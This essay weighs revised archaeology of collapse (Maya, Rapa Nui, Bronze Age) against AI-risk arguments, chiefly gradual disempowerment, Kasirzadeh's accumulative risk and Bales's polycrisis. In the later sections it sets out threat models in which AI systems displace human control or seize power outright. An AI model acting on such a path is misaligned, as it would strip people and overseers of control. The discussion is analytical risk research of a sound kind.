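# What revised archaeology of societal collapse implies for gradual disempowerment arguments

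## What does "collapse" mean, and why do archaeologists argue about the word?

Societal collapse is the rapid breakdown of a state or other complex society. The best-known examples are the Classic Maya cities of Central America, Rapa Nui (Easter Island) in the Pacific, and the palace kingdoms and empires of the eastern Mediterranean at the end of the Bronze Age, around 1200 BC. Popular books and documentaries have presented each as a sudden fall. Archaeologists have since revised all three accounts and now describe decline that came at different times in different places, political systems that changed form, and ordinary people who lived through these changes.

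Some writers on AI risk use the history of collapse as evidence. One of their arguments concerns gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their work and judgment, without any sudden takeover. Do such arguments depend on the old stories of collapse, and do they still hold if those stories are wrong? To answer that, we need to distinguish a society slowly falling apart from people losing influence over institutions that keep running, because evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other.

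### Two definitions and an invented kingdom

Many archaeologists start from the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), under which a society has collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity" (quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Collapse*). Complexity here means, roughly, how many distinct parts and levels a society has. Its usual signs include social classes, specialised trades, central control, law, monuments, organised trade and a single government over a wide territory (Roman, 2023, *Theories and Models*). A level is "established" if the society has been at it, or heading towards it, for more than one or two generations (Tainter, reproduced in Synthetic Zero's *Joseph Tainter on 'Collapse'*, 2021). Tainter took "rapid" to mean a few decades, according to Middleton's review of the field,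 *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2012). He classed slower or milder losses as weakness and decline.

Jared Diamond, a geographer, reached a far larger audience with *Collapse: How Societies Choose to Fail or Succeed* (2005). Diamond defines collapse as "a drastic decrease in human population size and/or political/economic/social ...", provided the loss covers a large area and lasts. The definition has no requirement about speed. In a line Middleton quotes, Diamond also admits that collapse is the extreme end of a range of milder declines and that the cut-off is arbitrary.

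A hypothetical kingdom in a river valley is two centuries old and has a king, a palace, a staff of scribes and forty villages. Over thirty years, rivals burn the palace, nobody manages to found a new dynasty, and the last scribe dies without training a pupil. The villagers stay, plant the same crops and make the same pots, and their population stays about the same.

Under Tainter's definition the kingdom has collapsed, and the good health of the villagers has no bearing on the verdict. Diamond's definition gives the same result only if a loss of complexity is enough by itself, as the "or" implies. Middleton, in *Do civilisations collapse?*, takes Diamond to mean mainly the deaths of many people, and on that reading nothing in the valley qualifies. The archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee have used a stricter sense still, "the end of a social order and its people". By that standard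 the valley is a story of survival. Small changes to the story shuffle the answers again:

| What happens in the valley | Tainter | Diamond | McAnany and Yoffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palace and writing vanish in 30 years; the villagers stay | Collapse | Collapse, if lost complexity is enough | No collapse |
| The same losses take 300 years | Decline | Collapse, if lost complexity is enough | No collapse |
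| Plague kills half the villagers; king and scribes carry on | No collapse | Collapse | No collapse |
| King and scribes carry on; the villagers lose all say in how the king rules | No collapse | No collapse | No collapse |

Of these cases, the kingdom that keeps running while its villagers lose their say is closest to gradual disempowerment, but no definition of collapse covers it.

Many archaeologists would call the original story a transformation, a change in which a political order ends or shrinks while people, skills, beliefs or settlements carry on in a new form. The same events can be both a collapse and a transformation, because the two words apply to different things. Middleton argues that states collapse, whereas civilisations, meaning broad sets of traditions, transform. The western Roman Empire ceased to exist as a political unit in the fifth century AD, but the new rulers of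 its former provinces went on using parts of Roman culture. Many scholars also call the break-up of an empire a collapse, but George Cowgill, an archaeologist of ancient Mexico, wanted to drop the word even there, since the pieces may be as complex as they ever were.

The word "transformation" also has critics. The Roman historian Bryan Ward-Perkins complained that a European research project on the "transformation of the Roman world" gave no hint of decline, crisis or even an end. Middleton grants that a neutral word such as "transition" may describe the politics and the pottery correctly and still hide what people went through. Calling the change in the invented valley a "transition", for example, would leave out the fact that somebody died defending the palace.

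### The argument over Diamond's *Collapse*

Diamond compared societies that fell with societies that lasted. As a reviewer in American Scientist explains, he examined each through what he calls a "five-point framework": environmental damage, climate change, hostile neighbours, the loss of trading partners, and the society's response to its problems. His most memorable cases, above all Rapa Nui, were those in which people ruined their own surroundings. He drew on them to warn that steep decline can begin only a decade or two after a society's population, wealth and power peak, because that is also when people do the most damage to the land they live on. He thought societies could avoid this by planning for the long term and giving up values that no longer serve them. He did not claim that the environment explains every fall, and named the Soviet Union and Carthage as counter-examples.

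Fifteen archaeologists, anthropologists and historians replied to Diamond in *Questioning Collapse* (2009), which McAnany and Yoffee edited. A review on the anthropology blog Savage Minds, also titled *Questioning Collapse* (2010), sorts their objections by the key words of Diamond's title. On "collapse", they point out that millions of Maya are alive today. On success, they note that the Norse colony in Greenland, which Diamond counts as a failure, lasted longer than any of his modern successes has so far. On "choose", they object that different groups within a society make different decisions for different reasons, and the result may be something nobody chose. Several contributors also blame colonial conquest for destruction that Diamond attributes to environmental mistakes.

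Diamond responded by reviewing the book in *Nature* in February 2010. iMediaEthics' *Jared Diamond reviews book about himself in Nature (Journal)* (2010) criticized him for not making clear that the book attacked his own, though the note at the end of the review named him as the author of *Collapse*. His argument is harder to dismiss. In lines that Savage Minds quotes, he wrote that it made no sense to him to call a society resilient if it "loses writing, state government and great art for centuries". He argued that the initial decline is important enough to be called a collapse even where many people survive and later rebuild. He also accused his critics of preferring a hopeful message to a realistic one and of offering no alternative explanation.

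Twelve of the contributors replied in an open letter, *From the Editors of Questioning Collapse* (McAnany, Yoffee and colleagues, 2010). They argued that not everybody died, and that many people "survived (and even flourished) under changed political and cultural circumstances". In their view, Diamond kept confusing profound social change with biological extinction.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Diamond concedes that many people may survive a collapse and that complex societies can grow back. McAnany and colleagues concede that the change was profound. The Savage Minds reviewer concluded that, on resilience, the two sides were talking past each other about interpretation, not facts. He mostly took the critics' side and disclosed that he worked in the same department as one of them. His conclusion seems right about the word "collapse", but some of the dispute was factual.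 Diamond held that the Greenland Norse starved, and the letter-writers answered that the standard study of the colony's remains offers no evidence of it. They also deny that a lush forest ever stood in Chaco Canyon in New Mexico, where Diamond blamed deforestation. But they say that builders fetched timber from further and further away as nearby forests ran out, which supports a good part of his argument.

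Middleton has repeatedly criticised both camps. In the 2012 review he objects that Diamond's stress on population does not fit many well-known collapses, and that McAnany and Yoffee seem to suggest that collapse almost never happens. Collapses that wipe out a whole population may be rare, he argues, but political collapse recurs throughout history. He also worries that readers will take the talk of resilience to mean that environmental change is nothing to fear. In *Understanding Collapse* (2017) he devotes a dozen chapters to cases from Old Kingdom Egypt to Rapa Nui and declines to offer a grand theory. There he criticises Tainter for using very short case studies and writing the longer ones to confirm his own theory, and Diamond for choosing an environmental slant in advance. In the essay on civilisations, Middleton concedes that "collapse" describes well what happened in Mycenaean Greece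 around 1200 BC, and that the population probably fell over time.

Archaeologists have largely moved toward his view. Lawler's *Collapse?* reports on a meeting in Cambridge where scholars argued that true social collapse is rare, and Middleton's *Collapse Studies in Archaeology from 2012 to 2023* (2024) finds that apocalyptic stories and environmental determinism have become less acceptable. Archaeologists still differ on method. Ronald Faulseit, an archaeologist quoted in P2P Foundation's *Resilience and Revitalization After Collapse*, describes a split between researchers who look for patterns across many societies and those who want to understand one society in its own terms. The first group tends to see collapse and the second resilience. Outside archaeology, the older list is still in use. *Catastrophic climate change and the collapse of human societies*, a 2023 paper, treats the Maya,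 Rome, Norse Greenland and Easter Island as similar cases of collapse, although it allows for many causes at once.

### How archaeologists know what happened, and when

Archaeologists need dates to tell whether a decline was sudden, and most dates from the deep past have wide margins of error. Radiocarbon dating works on anything that was once alive. A plant or animal takes in radioactive carbon-14 until it dies, after which half of what remains decays about every 5,700 years. A laboratory measures how much is left and converts the result into a range of calendar years, using tree rings and other material of known age because the amount of carbon-14 in the air has varied. A charred roof beam is harder to interpret because radiocarbon dates the growth of the wood rather than the fire.

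Suppose people abandon ten villages one at a time, a decade apart, from 1250 to 1160 BC, and each radiocarbon date is centred on the true year, with a 95 per cent range of eighty years either side. The range for the first abandonment is 1330 to 1170 BC, and the range for the last is 1240 to 1080 BC. All ten ranges overlap from 1240 to 1170 BC. A single disaster in 1200 BC would fit every date, so ninety years of gradual abandonment could be mistaken for one sudden event.

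The opposite error is also possible. If raiders burned all ten villages in one summer, dates with the same margin would typically scatter over more than a century, and an archaeologist might describe a slow decline that never happened. So coarse dates do not favour the revised stories over the old ones. Archaeologists can narrow the ranges by dating many samples whose order in the ground they already know.

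Climate evidence adds to the difficulty. Researchers infer past climate or land use from proxy records, which are natural archives such as stalagmites, tree rings and lake cores, and many of these have dating errors. Their precision also varies widely. Scholars looking for a drought behind the fall of the Hittite Empire, in what is now Turkey, had proposed dry spells lasting a century or more, whereas *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc* (2023) dates a drought to a few specific years. Middleton complains that much of the climate evidence scholars have applied to Mycenaean Greece comes from as far away as the Adriatic and Israel. *Beyond megadrought and collapse in the Northern Levant*, a study of dates from the site of Tell Tayinat, opens with the caution that even a good match in time leaves the cause open. A bad match is more informative, because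 it can refute a causal claim.

Population figures mostly come from settlement survey. Teams walk the landscape, record scatters of broken pottery, and use the pottery's style to assign each site to a period. These periods can be long, so twenty farms from the same two centuries might all have been occupied at once, or they might be the homes of five families who each moved every fifty years. Middleton warns that sites may not have been in use at the same time, and that some kinds of settlement leave much less to find than others. If frightened villagers move into a few defensible towns, the number of sites falls sharply while the number of people stays the same.

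Written sources are limited evidence here because most people who could write in early states worked for rulers. Writing tends to stop when the rulers lose power, so a "dark age" is partly just a period with few texts. Tainter has observed that what disappears in a collapse is mostly associated with elites, so life for the majority may have changed little.

Where texts do survive, their authors had reasons for writing them. Ankhtifi governed a province in southern Egypt early in the First Intermediate Period, the time of divided rule after the Old Kingdom. Hammer's *‘I Am the Champion Who Has No Peer!’* dates the period to roughly 2160–2055 BC and takes its title from Ankhtifi's description of himself in the autobiography on the pillars of his tomb at Mo'alla. The autobiography also contains a famous account of famine. In the version on the website Facts and Details, he says that "All of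 Upper Egypt was dying of hunger", to the point of people eating children, and that he gave bread to the hungry and clothes to the naked.

Ankhtifi had reason to exaggerate the hunger, so this may not be a reliable eyewitness report of a country starving after its government fell. Officials of the Old Kingdom had boasted of the king's favour, but Ankhtifi, who mentions no reigning king in the autobiography, had to boast of himself, and relieving a worse famine made him look greater. Giving bread to the hungry was also a stock phrase. At Dendera, further north, men of fairly humble office made similar claims on monuments that were very expensive by local standards. There may well have been a famine, since hunger is a common theme in texts of the period. But nobody can work out from Ankhtifi's tomb how many people died of it, or whether the farmers of Upper Egypt were any hungrier than in other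 bad years under a strong king.

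## How does the gradual disempowerment argument work, and what does it assume about history?

A governor like Ankhtifi had a practical reason to feed the people of his province, because they grew his grain and fought his battles. The gradual disempowerment argument is about what happens to that reason once machines can do the growing and the fighting. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) presented it in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* at a machine-learning conference in July, six months after they posted a longer version online. They argue that people could lose their influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

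In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a mostly admiring commentary, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns that the process is slow only by comparison with a sudden AI takeover. He quotes an estimate of five to ten years. The collapses Tainter calls "rapid" take a few decades, so by archaeological standards gradual disempowerment might well count as sudden.

### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that large social systems, such as governments and markets, are currently "fairly aligned" with people. Whether or not these systems are just, they mostly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they always will. Mowshowitz thinks even this is generous. In his view, our institutions often do a terrible job, and we get by because modern societies have so much surplus to waste.

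Their second claim is that two things keep the systems serving people. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people's labour and thinking, which creates an incentive to keep people alive, educated and tolerably content even where nobody votes. This is implicit alignment, the degree to which institutions serve people because they need people's labour, taxes, consent or participation. Kulveit and colleagues add that we easily overlook it because "we have never seen its absence". That is a large admission for an argument that appeals to history, because if no society has ever run without people, no past case can show directly what such a society would do. Historians can offer only partial cases to extrapolate from.

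Third, if the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of control weaken. Suppose a government raises 100 billion dollars a year, 90 billion from taxes on people's work and 10 billion from taxes on AI companies. A policy that leaves people too ill or too angry to do a tenth of their work costs the treasury 9 billion. If the two shares were swapped, the same policy would cost 1 billion. Public health could then become a lower priority even if the finance minister cared about people as much as before.

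The fourth claim is that some existing incentives are already bad for people, and AI may follow them more effectively than people do. David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, used clickbait as an example on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Viewers regret the hours they spend on it, and its makers know it isn't worthwhile. But any maker who switches to something better loses their audience, and that would still be true if every maker had an obedient AI.

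Fifth, the systems depend on one another, so trouble in one spreads to the others. Sixth, if enough of them drift far enough, people become "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and may not even be able to keep themselves alive. Kulveit and colleagues call this an existential catastrophe, a term that covers human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

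The first two claims describe the world so far, and the other four are forecasts that could be wrong even if the first two are right.

### One mechanism for each system, and the loop between them

In the economy, disempowerment works through the loss of wages. Most people influence what the economy produces by earning money and spending it. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that does not, which puts pressure on even those employers who would rather keep people. As wages shrink as a share of all income, people matter less as customers, and producers cater to whoever has the money, including other automated firms. Duvenaud also expects attitudes to change. He told 80,000 Hours that once machines operate better than surgeons do, a hospital that puts a human in charge of an operation will look reckless.

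Economists' standard objection is that, by the principle of comparative advantage, a worker who is worse than a machine at everything can still profitably do whatever she is least bad at, so there is always some wage at which it pays to hire her. Duvenaud accepts the principle but points out that employing people is a nuisance, and that firms do not want to hire twelve-year-olds even at a dollar an hour. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, added that machines may eventually do the work for less than it costs to feed a person, in which case the wage would be too low to live on.

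None of this has to happen soon. On 80,000 Hours, Wiblin granted that AI may take quite a while to cause mass unemployment, because machines might have to be well above human level before people cannot get jobs at all. He thought this would only delay the outcome.

Wiblin called culture the least fleshed-out part of the argument. Customs, stories and beliefs have always needed human minds to keep them and pass them on. A custom that ruins its followers tends to die out, which roughly limits how harmful a culture can get. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems will also write songs and arguments and pass them to one another, so that an idea can spread without benefiting any person. Tom Davidson, another researcher on AI risk, objected that people with money to spend will still attract culture that suits them. Duvenaud replied on 80,000 Hours that this niche may well survive but will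 be tiny compared with what machines produce for each other.

Duvenaud's example from the present is weaker. In August 2025 OpenAI tried to retire its GPT-4o model, but backed down when users who had grown attached to it protested. Duvenaud saw this as an unplanned culture directing resources towards a machine. Wiblin could not see how this disempowered anybody, and Duvenaud agreed that in itself it did not, since people had wanted more GPT-4o and got it.

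Finally, states need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits and has automated police and soldiers can do without much of this, so it has less reason to listen to its people. Duvenaud recalled the Canadian truck drivers who drove to the capital and honked for weeks to protest a vaccine rule. In an automated economy, he said, no protester will have a big truck. A coup also becomes easier, because a would-be dictator only has to control the software that runs a robot army instead of persuading a great many soldiers.

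Mowshowitz doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. He alludes to Mitt Romney's remark about the 47 per cent of Americans who paid no federal income tax, people who could still vote. He puts more weight on people's ability to strike, rebel or stop turning up, and thinks the six claims leave too little room for physical rebellion. If he is right, the danger point comes when machines can replace soldiers and essential workers, which could be well after they have replaced most taxpayers.

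In principle, each system could correct the others. Voters could demand laws to protect human jobs, and customers could avoid firms that lay off all their workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to fail because economic power brings influence over both politics and public opinion. A company that automates early makes larger profits and spends some of them on lobbying and publicity. The public grows used to automation, lawmakers loosen the rules, and the company automates further. Governments face similar pressure from abroad, since a country that holds back may fall behind one that does not. Duvenaud's main hope is that good AI advice will help people recognise the danger and agree to avoid it. But he said people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, and gave the First World War as an example.

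*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)* criticises this scenario and a related one for what they leave out. The scenario also depends heavily on the strength of competition. Wiblin was not sure that rivalry between countries would be fierce enough to make a prime minister take away people's freedoms. Duvenaud had no measurement of how strong that rivalry would be, and nobody else seems to have one.

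### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The longer version of the paper distinguishes between relative and absolute disempowerment. People who are relatively disempowered control a shrinking share of the world's resources but may well be richer than before, while those who are absolutely disempowered can no longer secure what they need.

Suppose the economy produces 100 units a year and people receive 90 of them. Output then grows to 10,000 units while people's share falls to 5 per cent. They now receive 500 units, so their standard of living has risen even though they account for far less of the economy. Now suppose machines compete with people for land, and the cost of feeding and housing everybody rises from 20 units to 600. People's income is still more than five times what it was, but it no longer covers their food and housing.

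Duvenaud expects roughly this order of events. On 80,000 Hours, he described a possibly long and pleasant phase in which goods and services get cheaper and people enjoy their luxury apartments. The frightening phase comes later, when the machine economy has doubled so many times that land, energy or another basic resource runs short. By then, a family living on its own acre may look "criminally decadent" to everyone else.

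Wiblin thought people would surely have negotiated some protected share of the Earth by that stage, since it would be tiny compared with the resources of the solar system. Duvenaud asked who would be on the other side of the deal. He compared people to monkeys in a forest beside a growing city. The monkeys are safe if a single government decides to keep the forest, but if the city grows one house at a time, somebody will eventually want the last few trees. He conceded that he had no "slam-dunk story" in which people eventually lose even a small income.

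The step from relative to absolute loss is therefore the most speculative part of the argument. The conclusion may hold without it, because Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of human influence as a catastrophe in itself. A reader who thinks losing control would be acceptable if people stayed comfortable can accept all the mechanisms they describe and still deny that the outcome would be a catastrophe.

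### What the paper takes from history

The boldest historical statement is in the introduction to the longer version. According to it, past systems did things that we now find abhorrent, but all of them relied on people, which left people some influence over them. This reliance also meant that systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, which is the dependence claim. AI would remove the reliance, and so remove the limit on how badly institutions can fail people before they break down.

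Evidence for this claim must show that a state failed its people first and then fell because they stopped working, paying or fighting for it, not just that it was cruel and fell. A famine that came after the government had gone doesn't count, and neither does a conquest that would have succeeded against a well-fed population. The word "eventually" also makes the claim too easy to confirm, because almost every state in history has ended. A brutal kingdom that lasted four centuries and then lost a war could seem to confirm it. Kulveit and colleagues offer no case study in support, so whether real states fell this way has to be checked against the historical record.

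Duvenaud gave a blunter version on 80,000 Hours: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He said that even North Korea's government has to feed its farmers and soldiers, and that even the worst governments, including those of the USSR and Cambodia, have killed no more than "some small fraction" of their people. Cambodia is a poor example, because common estimates put deaths under the Khmer Rouge, who ruled from 1975 to 1979, at between a fifth and a quarter of the population, and a Vietnamese invasion removed them. Mowshowitz takes a darker view of this sort of history, writing that dictators had to keep people alive and productive and had to worry about revolt, yet their systems still went badly wrong again and again. Being needed may limit how badly rulers treat people, but they can still treat them very badly.

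The January 2025 paper does not mention the Maya, Rapa Nui or the end of the Bronze Age, so a new date for the abandonment of a Maya palace cannot undermine any of its evidence. Such a finding can affect the argument only through the dependence claim, which is general enough to cover every state that ever failed its people. Duvenaud did discuss the fall of empires in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that Rome grew more and more powerful until new religions and cultural rivalries formed inside it, and that all attempts by empires to make their values permanent have failed. He took this as a hint that competition will beat central control in the long run, but added that nobody should take his answer very seriously.

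In the section on culture, Kulveit and colleagues make a smaller claim of the same kind, that harmful practices stayed within limits because the communities that held them failed. Duvenaud jokingly illustrated this with the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he said believed in no violence and no sex. The example is doubtful because only the sect's small spiritual elite gave up sex, and the Cathars disappeared after a crusade and decades of inquisition. It does fit another of his points, that a group with a less competitive culture may be taken over by a stronger one. But that kind of selection favours cultures that win wars, even if they make their own members miserable.

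The section on the state draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers had to bargain with their subjects for the money and men they needed for war, and conceded rights and assemblies in the process. Duvenaud tells a similar story about Prussia, which he credits to the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In the eighteenth century, armies of musketeers began to beat knights and badly armed peasants, and a musket army needed educated men. The Prussian elite disliked the idea of an educated public but had to compete. Duvenaud reasons that if competition gave ordinary people their importance, it could also take it away.

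Prussia, however, is an awkward case for an argument about influence. Its kings promoted schooling and drilled recruits for generations before any Prussian voted for a national parliament. The need for capable subjects changed how the kings treated them, but for a long time it gave those subjects no say. Implicit alignment can therefore be strong where people have almost no deliberate control, and evidence that rulers looked after people they needed does not by itself show that those people had power.

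Rentier states are the closest available precedent for what worries Kulveit and colleagues, a state that lives on AI profits. A rentier state gets most of its income from a source other than its people's work, usually oil, and can therefore ignore them. On 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud contrasted Saudi Arabia, where princes' relatives hold comfortable make-work jobs and have very little political freedom, with Norway, where a strong democracy shared the money out. Norway was a democracy long before it found its North Sea oil, and Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before it struck oil in 1938. In these two countries, at least, oil money seems to have preserved the existing kind of government. Two countries prove little, but if the pattern holds, the main concern is the state of a country's institutions when the AI money arrives. Both governments also still need human soldiers, police and engineers,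 so neither shows what happens when a state no longer needs people's work at all.

In the argument, revolution is the last resort of people whom the state ignores. Kulveit and colleagues need to show only that rulers have feared revolt and sometimes behaved better because of that fear, not that revolts usually succeed.

The most familiar historical objection to the argument is that new technology has usually left people better off. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this happened because growing economies needed people to take part in them. That is plausible, but we cannot test it using past economies, because all of them needed people. In some, living standards hardly rose for centuries, so being needed cannot have been enough to make people better off. Nobody has been able to observe whether it was necessary, since that would require an economy that did not need people.

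### Aristocrats and kings

Duvenaud's favourite analogies come from Britain, and neither involves a collapse. Before the Industrial Revolution, he told 80,000 Hours, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs. Yet they largely missed out on the enormous new wealth that grew up around them. As far as he understands, they ended up slightly poorer while the country became much richer. Kings, who had once held absolute power, "very gradually" became figureheads as the important decisions moved to Parliament and the press. He uses both stories to argue against the idea that people will be safe because they will own the AIs. The longer version of the paper also mentions the landed aristocracy, citing *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, a post by the AI researcher Beren Millidge.

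This account simplifies the history. British landowners kept most of their wealth and much of their political power until about the 1880s, a century after steam engines began to drive factories. Those who owned coal or land that London was about to expand onto profited greatly from the new economy. The monarchy also lost power abruptly at times, as when Charles I was executed in 1649 and James II was overthrown in 1688. Duvenaud calls himself an amateur in these subjects and says he would be delighted if historians corrected him. A corrected version might say that an old elite can keep its fortune for as long as it owns something valuable in the new economy.

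In both cases the country prospered and its institutions kept running while one group lost control of them. Both are therefore good examples of relative disempowerment, and revised accounts of ancient collapse don't affect them. They also raise the question of whether the loss was bad. A commenter on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* observes that eighteenth-century aristocrats could in theory have tried to halt the Industrial Revolution to protect their position. On this view, if AIs deserve some control over the future, as children do, a peaceful handover to them need not be more troubling than the aristocrats' loss of power. Duvenaud disagrees, for reasons he admits are parochial. If his family and most of humanity died, he would consider that close to doom, however interesting their successors were.

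The lords also had an advantage that people displaced by AI may lack, because they gave way to other human beings, under laws that went on protecting their houses and savings. The country respected an idle class's property for two centuries, which is mildly reassuring, but nearly everyone else there still had to work.

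## Which other arguments about AI risk draw on past collapses?

The aristocrats and kings in Duvenaud's analogies lost influence over countries that kept functioning. Other writers on AI risk expect the country itself to break down, so past collapses seem more relevant to their arguments. They use these collapses in three ways. A collapse is a premise if the argument fails without it, and an illustration if the writer could remove it without weakening the argument. Past collapses can also supply a base rate, which is the frequency of past cases used as a probability. If 3 in every 100 states had fallen in a typical decade, a forecaster might start from a 3 per cent chance that a given state will fall in the next ten years. New archaeology can refute a premise or change a base rate, but it does little harm to an argument that uses a collapse only as an illustration.

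### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. She argues that most earlier writers had in mind a "decisive" route, in which a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe abruptly. For instance, the philosopher Toby Ord holds that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Her alternative is accumulative AI existential risk, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, where greenhouse gas emissions that each seem minor add up to a serious problem.

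Kasirzadeh takes her account of the process from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. The process starts with a disturbance, such as a software bug in one AI model. The disturbance spreads through the connections between systems, as the failure of one power station can spread through a grid. It then grows, either because AI systems build on one another's mistakes or because the effects feed back and make the original fault worse. In the final stage, which she calls a catastrophic transition, the system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly into a different state.

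Suppose a country has ten equal power stations and needs seven of them to meet demand. A cyberattack destroys one, and nobody loses power. The country never replaces it, then loses two more in the same way, still without an outage. The fourth attack is no bigger than the first, but it leaves six stations to carry the load of seven, and they overload and shut down one after another. Anyone monitoring only the electricity supply would have seen no decline before the blackout.

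Kasirzadeh applies this reasoning to the economy, politics and the military, which she treats as connected parts of one global system. Her main example is a scenario set in 2040 called "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, AI systems write propaganda that adapts to each reader, and people struggle to tell real documents from fakes. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids, while small laboratories design pathogens. Many people censor themselves because they assume somebody is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

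Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Errors in AI systems that were tolerable in normal times now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to organise a common response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh explains what triggers the collapse in this scenario, but not why it would be permanent. She ends the scenario with recovery "extremely challenging" and irreversible collapse a real possibility, which is less than her own definition requires. A blackout on three continents would still leave engineers who know how to rebuild a power station, and she does not explain what would stop them for good. She also does not say where the critical thresholds lie, and proposes computer simulations to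 test and refine the hypothesis.

She names no past civilisation in support of it. She mentions past collapses only when she raises an objection to her own argument, that none of them ended in human extinction or a collapse without recovery, and she replies that the modern world is closely connected. So her argument does not use history as a premise or even an illustration, and if anything the long record of recoveries counts against its last step.

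Gradual disempowerment could happen without a blackout. Power stations could run better than ever while most people lost all say over who gets the electricity. Yet this idea is easy to merge with Kasirzadeh's, in which small disruptions build up to a critical event, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) does so. The paper defines "gradual loss of control" in Kasirzadeh's terms, but its scenario, in which machines take people's jobs until people cannot afford to live, comes from Kulveit and colleagues.

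Chin also looked for a historical precedent for each of six AI risks. For gradual loss of control, Chin chose the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when one very large order and the automated selling that followed it wiped almost a trillion dollars off American shares. Prices rebounded within half an hour. The crash is a fair example of sudden failure after slow adoption, since traders had taken years to hand over to algorithms. It matches neither ending, though, because the damage was not permanent and, as Chin acknowledges, nobody lost their autonomy. For sudden loss of control, Chin chose the 1973 military coup in Chile. The other four precedents are the American anthrax attacks of 2001, the Stuxnet computer worm, the damage to the ozone layer and the Cold War, so none of the six is the collapse of a civilisation.

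### Polycrisis and the Maya kings

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) addresses similar risks but does use the history of collapse. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that AI could cause many kinds of harm, which together could do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects and could lead to an existential catastrophe. He does not claim this is likely. He compares himself to NASA engineers who work out how a mission might fail so they can decide what needs attention.

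Bales supports the second step by arguing that some of the harms would leave society less able to deal with any problem. Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what is wrong. A run of emergencies could exhaust institutions, as Covid stretched British hospitals. Inequality could break the social contract, as people who cannot get into the elite try to overthrow it and find support among others who have lost out. Bales takes this pattern from Peter Turchin, who studies political instability in past societies, and from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Rich people may also be able to shield themselves from the harm AI does to others, and so see little reason to act. He cites two pages of Diamond's *Collapse* for the claim that insulated elites contributed to past collapses.

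*Cocooned by privilege but driving on the edge* (Diamond, 2005) gives a short version of the argument, with the Maya kings and the chiefs of Easter Island as examples. Diamond wrote that the Maya kings let their land be deforested and kept fighting one another because they lived on taxes and had their food brought to them. They did not notice that the commoners were slowly becoming malnourished, and had secured for themselves "the privilege of being the last to starve". Diamond saw the same danger in the gated communities of Los Angeles, with their security guards, private health insurance and bottled water.

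A revised account of the Maya could therefore weaken a 2025 paper on AI that cites Diamond, but only slightly. If archaeologists showed that the kings went hungry along with their subjects, Bales would lose one citation for one of his four mechanisms, but people who can pay for a private hospital would still have less reason to worry about the public one. His argument depends more on Turchin, because the claim that frustrated would-be elites bring down governments is a generalisation from past cases.

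Bales describes three ways a polycrisis could end in catastrophe. A few people, companies or countries could gain nearly all the power and keep it. AI systems could come to make the decisions that shape society, with nobody able to take back control, which is essentially gradual disempowerment. Or AI systems could seize power outright. For this last scenario, he mentions another historical theory, that the Spanish found it easier to conquer much of South America than North America because power in South America was already concentrated and could be captured in a single strike.

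None of these endings is a collapse in Tainter's sense, and the first could produce very strong states. Bales suggests that AI might first weaken a government and allow a coup, and that the new rulers could then use AI to control everybody else. In that sequence, a society falls apart before people lose their influence, so evidence about how states break down would also be relevant to disempowerment, though not to the version in which institutions keep running throughout.

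### Odds from the history of empires

The most direct attempt at a base rate is a series of blog posts from 2022. The blogger puts the chance that the United States or much of the West will collapse at 31 per cent by 2033 and 92 per cent by 2070. These estimates rest only on the assumption that existing kinds of AI system, such as the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, will grow more capable and remain badly aligned with human interests. They don't depend on anyone building human-level AI.

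The theory behind the numbers comes from Ibn Khaldun, a fourteenth-century North African historian who thought that dynasties rise on *asabiyya*, or group solidarity. In his account, hardy peoples who depend on their kin conquer richer and less united ones, lose their own solidarity in comfort, and fall in turn. The blogger adds that social media speeds up the decline because its algorithms promote whatever divides people. A country in that condition would also be worse at dealing with more advanced AI when it arrived.

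According to the posts, an empire lasts about 250 years, give or take 20, and the United States reaches that age in 2026. The figure of 250 comes from John Glubb, a British general who wrote in the 1970s; Ibn Khaldun gave a dynasty about 120 years. If 250 years were only an average and the risk were the same every year, an empire would have about a 4 per cent chance of falling in any eleven-year period. If lifespans instead clustered around 250 years with a standard deviation of 20, a country that was 246 years old in 2022 would have about a 37 per cent chance of falling by 2033. The estimated risk therefore differs roughly ninefold depending on whether states become more likely to fall as they get older. The blogger shows no calculation and puts more weight on solidarity than on the exact lifespan.

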